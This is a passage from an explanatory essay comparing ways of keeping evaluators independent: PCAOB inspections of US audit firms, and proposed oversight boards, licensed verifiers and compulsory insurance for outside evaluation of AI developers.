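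In the United States, public companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Congress kept this arrangement after the energy company Enron collapsed, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned consulting fees from Enron as well as audit fees. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people blame the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client for the reckless accounting that followed.

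The board inspects the six largest firms every year. Its inspectors pick some of each firm's audits, go through the files and record a serious deficiency if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

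| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these figures don't show how often each firm's audits are deficient overall. Even if EY's 64 inspected audits had been a random sample, three deficient ones would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 13%.

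There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it wasn't allowed to inspect, most of whom were abroad. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

The latest figures are harder to interpret. For the first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, the combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He adds that the board published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but has said little about this one. The reports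 on the four firms are dated up to nine weeks apart, which Kramer says could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though he admits that this is speculation. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

The drop is too large to be chance. Auditors may have improved, inspectors may have become more lenient, or inspectors may have picked easier audits. Inspectors still find problems. They faulted a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected. But these findings don't answer Kramer's main worry, that the board has gone easy on the largest and most influential firms.

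A separate team could settle the matter with a backcheck, inspecting a random sample of the same 256 Big Four audits again without seeing the first results. Outsiders can't do this, because the law keeps most of the inspection process confidential. Kramer suggests that the companies' audit committees ask their auditors, and Congress ask the board, which findings disappeared between the draft and the final report. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, told CFO Brew that it "should not be kind of a black box".

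### The inspectors' own position

Like Hurwicz's guards, the board depends on whoever oversees it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of its members. It also cut the board's budget by nearly 10%, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The fines the board imposed fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the board was planning to close the office that represents investors.

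In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis says inspectors now draw conclusions about a whole firm from a "non-statistical sample" of its audits. He wants them to examine the firm's system of quality control instead, and to use individual audits mainly to confirm how that system works in practice. He is right that the sample is weak, but a random sample would fix that more directly. Inspectors will still need to read many files, because a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and ignore them, as happened under Gujarat's old audit system.

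In September 2026 the board also dropped a plan for another layer of checking before it took effect. The rule, adopted in 2024, would have required any firm auditing more than 100 public companies to have an outsider evaluate the firm's judgments about its own quality controls. Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reports Logothetis's reasoning that the outsider might protect the relationship instead of challenging the firm, because the firm would choose and pay the outsider and could remove them. Investors on an advisory group objected that some independent challenge was critical. The SEC approved the change on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, and the amended standard takes effect on 15 December.

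Logothetis's argument is good, but it applies equally to ordinary company audits, where the company chooses and pays the auditor. It supports having someone else appoint the auditor at least as much as it supports having no outsider. He said this would be difficult to arrange for private audit firms. It may be difficult, but the researchers in Gujarat arranged it for 233 private plants.

### An oversight board for AI audits

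Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set standards for audits, monitor auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also make developers change auditors regularly and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Unlike the PCAOB's system, the plan might take the choice of auditor away from the audited company. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.

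The evidence for these rules varies. Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment and research on vehicle emissions tests, which found that car owners were less likely to return to a testing station that had failed them. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. But evidence that rotating auditors helps is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. This would be a serious problem in AI, where understanding a developer's systems can take months.

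Rules for choosing, paying and inspecting auditors are partly meant to prevent audit-washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make its product look trustworthy. Raji and colleagues describe an audit that HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask.

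An audit like HireVue's can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, because most people hear only that the product passed. Backchecks wouldn't catch this, since a second auditor answering the same narrow question would get the same result. To prevent it, someone other than the vendor must decide what the audit covers and publish the full audit. Raji and colleagues go further, saying that an audit may hardly differ from a company's check on itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

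### Licensed verifiers

Most bills on this subject would have the government set the results it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. These verifiers would compete for developers' business. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers would be closer to the work and could update their standards faster.

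The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have made certification voluntary and protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut has passed a law that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. Certification there will help a company in court but will not shield it completely.

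A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly on the grounds that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. That is true, but they do choose their auditors, and AI developers would choose their verifiers under most of these proposals. This is the main objection in "Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees". A developer that needs a certificate has a reason to choose the verifier most likely to grant one, which gives verifiers that want business a reason to grant certificates readily.

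The threat of losing a licence, which supporters can cite as a check on lenient verifiers, was weak under a similar system that Gujarat once used. The regulator certified auditors and could strike them off, plants chose and paid them, and 29% of the readings were false. The threat was weak because nobody routinely repeated the measurements. Whether licensed verifiers do better will depend on how often the government rechecks their work and whether it has enough skilled staff to do so.

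### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

"Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees" proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risks has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to assess them accurately. It can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that one insurer may cover many companies and so gain more from safety research than any single company would. The post compares this to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection.

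This works best for losses that are common enough to measure and small enough for the insurer to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on preventing the disaster. It might also collect premiums for decades before anyone learned it had misjudged the risk.

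Insurers also need information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see which models their customers are running or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' defences. CSIS is discussing businesses that use AI, and it may be easier to inspect a few large developers. But an insurer would still need skilled evaluators, so insurance would change whom they work for without replacing them.

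| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Who bears the loss from a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory | People near the plant |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, by lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges | People near the plant, though inaccurate auditors earn less |
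| US company accounts | The company | The company | The PCAOB, for a sample of audits | Mainly investors |
| Oversight board for AI | A regulator or accreditation body | A central fund | The board | People the system harms |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The government | People the system harms, especially if certification limits lawsuits |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer or the people harmed |

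Insurance is the only arrangement here in which the party that selects the evaluator also loses money if the evaluator is wrong. But the developer would still choose the insurer, and could look for one that asks few questions. A regulator could combine the proposals by requiring insurance for ordinary losses and assigning evaluators itself for disasters that no insurer could pay for.

### Who is making the proposals

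Many of the people proposing these systems have a stake in them. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea of licensed verifiers into model legislation and backed SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes growing agreement on the group's own model. On the page of its website that carries Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

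Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI developers. According to a separate article in Fortune (2026), its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and it has also received donations from current and former employees of AI developers, though not from executives. Brundage has suggested that insurers might demand audits, which could bring business to one of AVERI's funders.

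The evaluators Fathom interviewed would also gain. They want accreditation, clearer liability rules and specialised insurance. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. He is probably right, but accreditation also protects established firms from new competitors. Chowdhury says that being a purely independent evaluator is currently "nearly impossible".

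### Outside evaluation of AI developers in late 2026

In the United States, the laws aimed at leading developers mostly require disclosure. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that California, Illinois and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain what they do about catastrophic risks. Fathom complains that developers still evaluate their own work. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but readers must still rely on the developer's account of whether it followed its published framework. The FRONTIER Act would add an outside check, but it is still only a bill.

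Evaluators depend heavily on developers for access. A developer can decide which version of a model they test, how long they have and whether they see anything besides its outputs. It may also insist on reading their report before publication. Evaluators who proceed without permission take legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising system, and that Instagram threatened auditors in Germany with legal action. These cases are several years old and involve social media, but evaluators who will need a developer's cooperation in the future have a similar, milder worry.

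International promises are vague. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. They also left open who decides when testing is appropriate, and a developer that decides for itself can keep the promise without allowing any outside testing.

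Evaluators also learn much from a developer's staff, who know which tests the model failed and what the company hasn't tried. Relying on staff for this information can be delicate, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

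Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell an evaluator, because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. A developer and an evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing beforehand which staff may speak to the evaluator and about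 what. A regulator could require such an agreement and let the evaluator report any breach directly.
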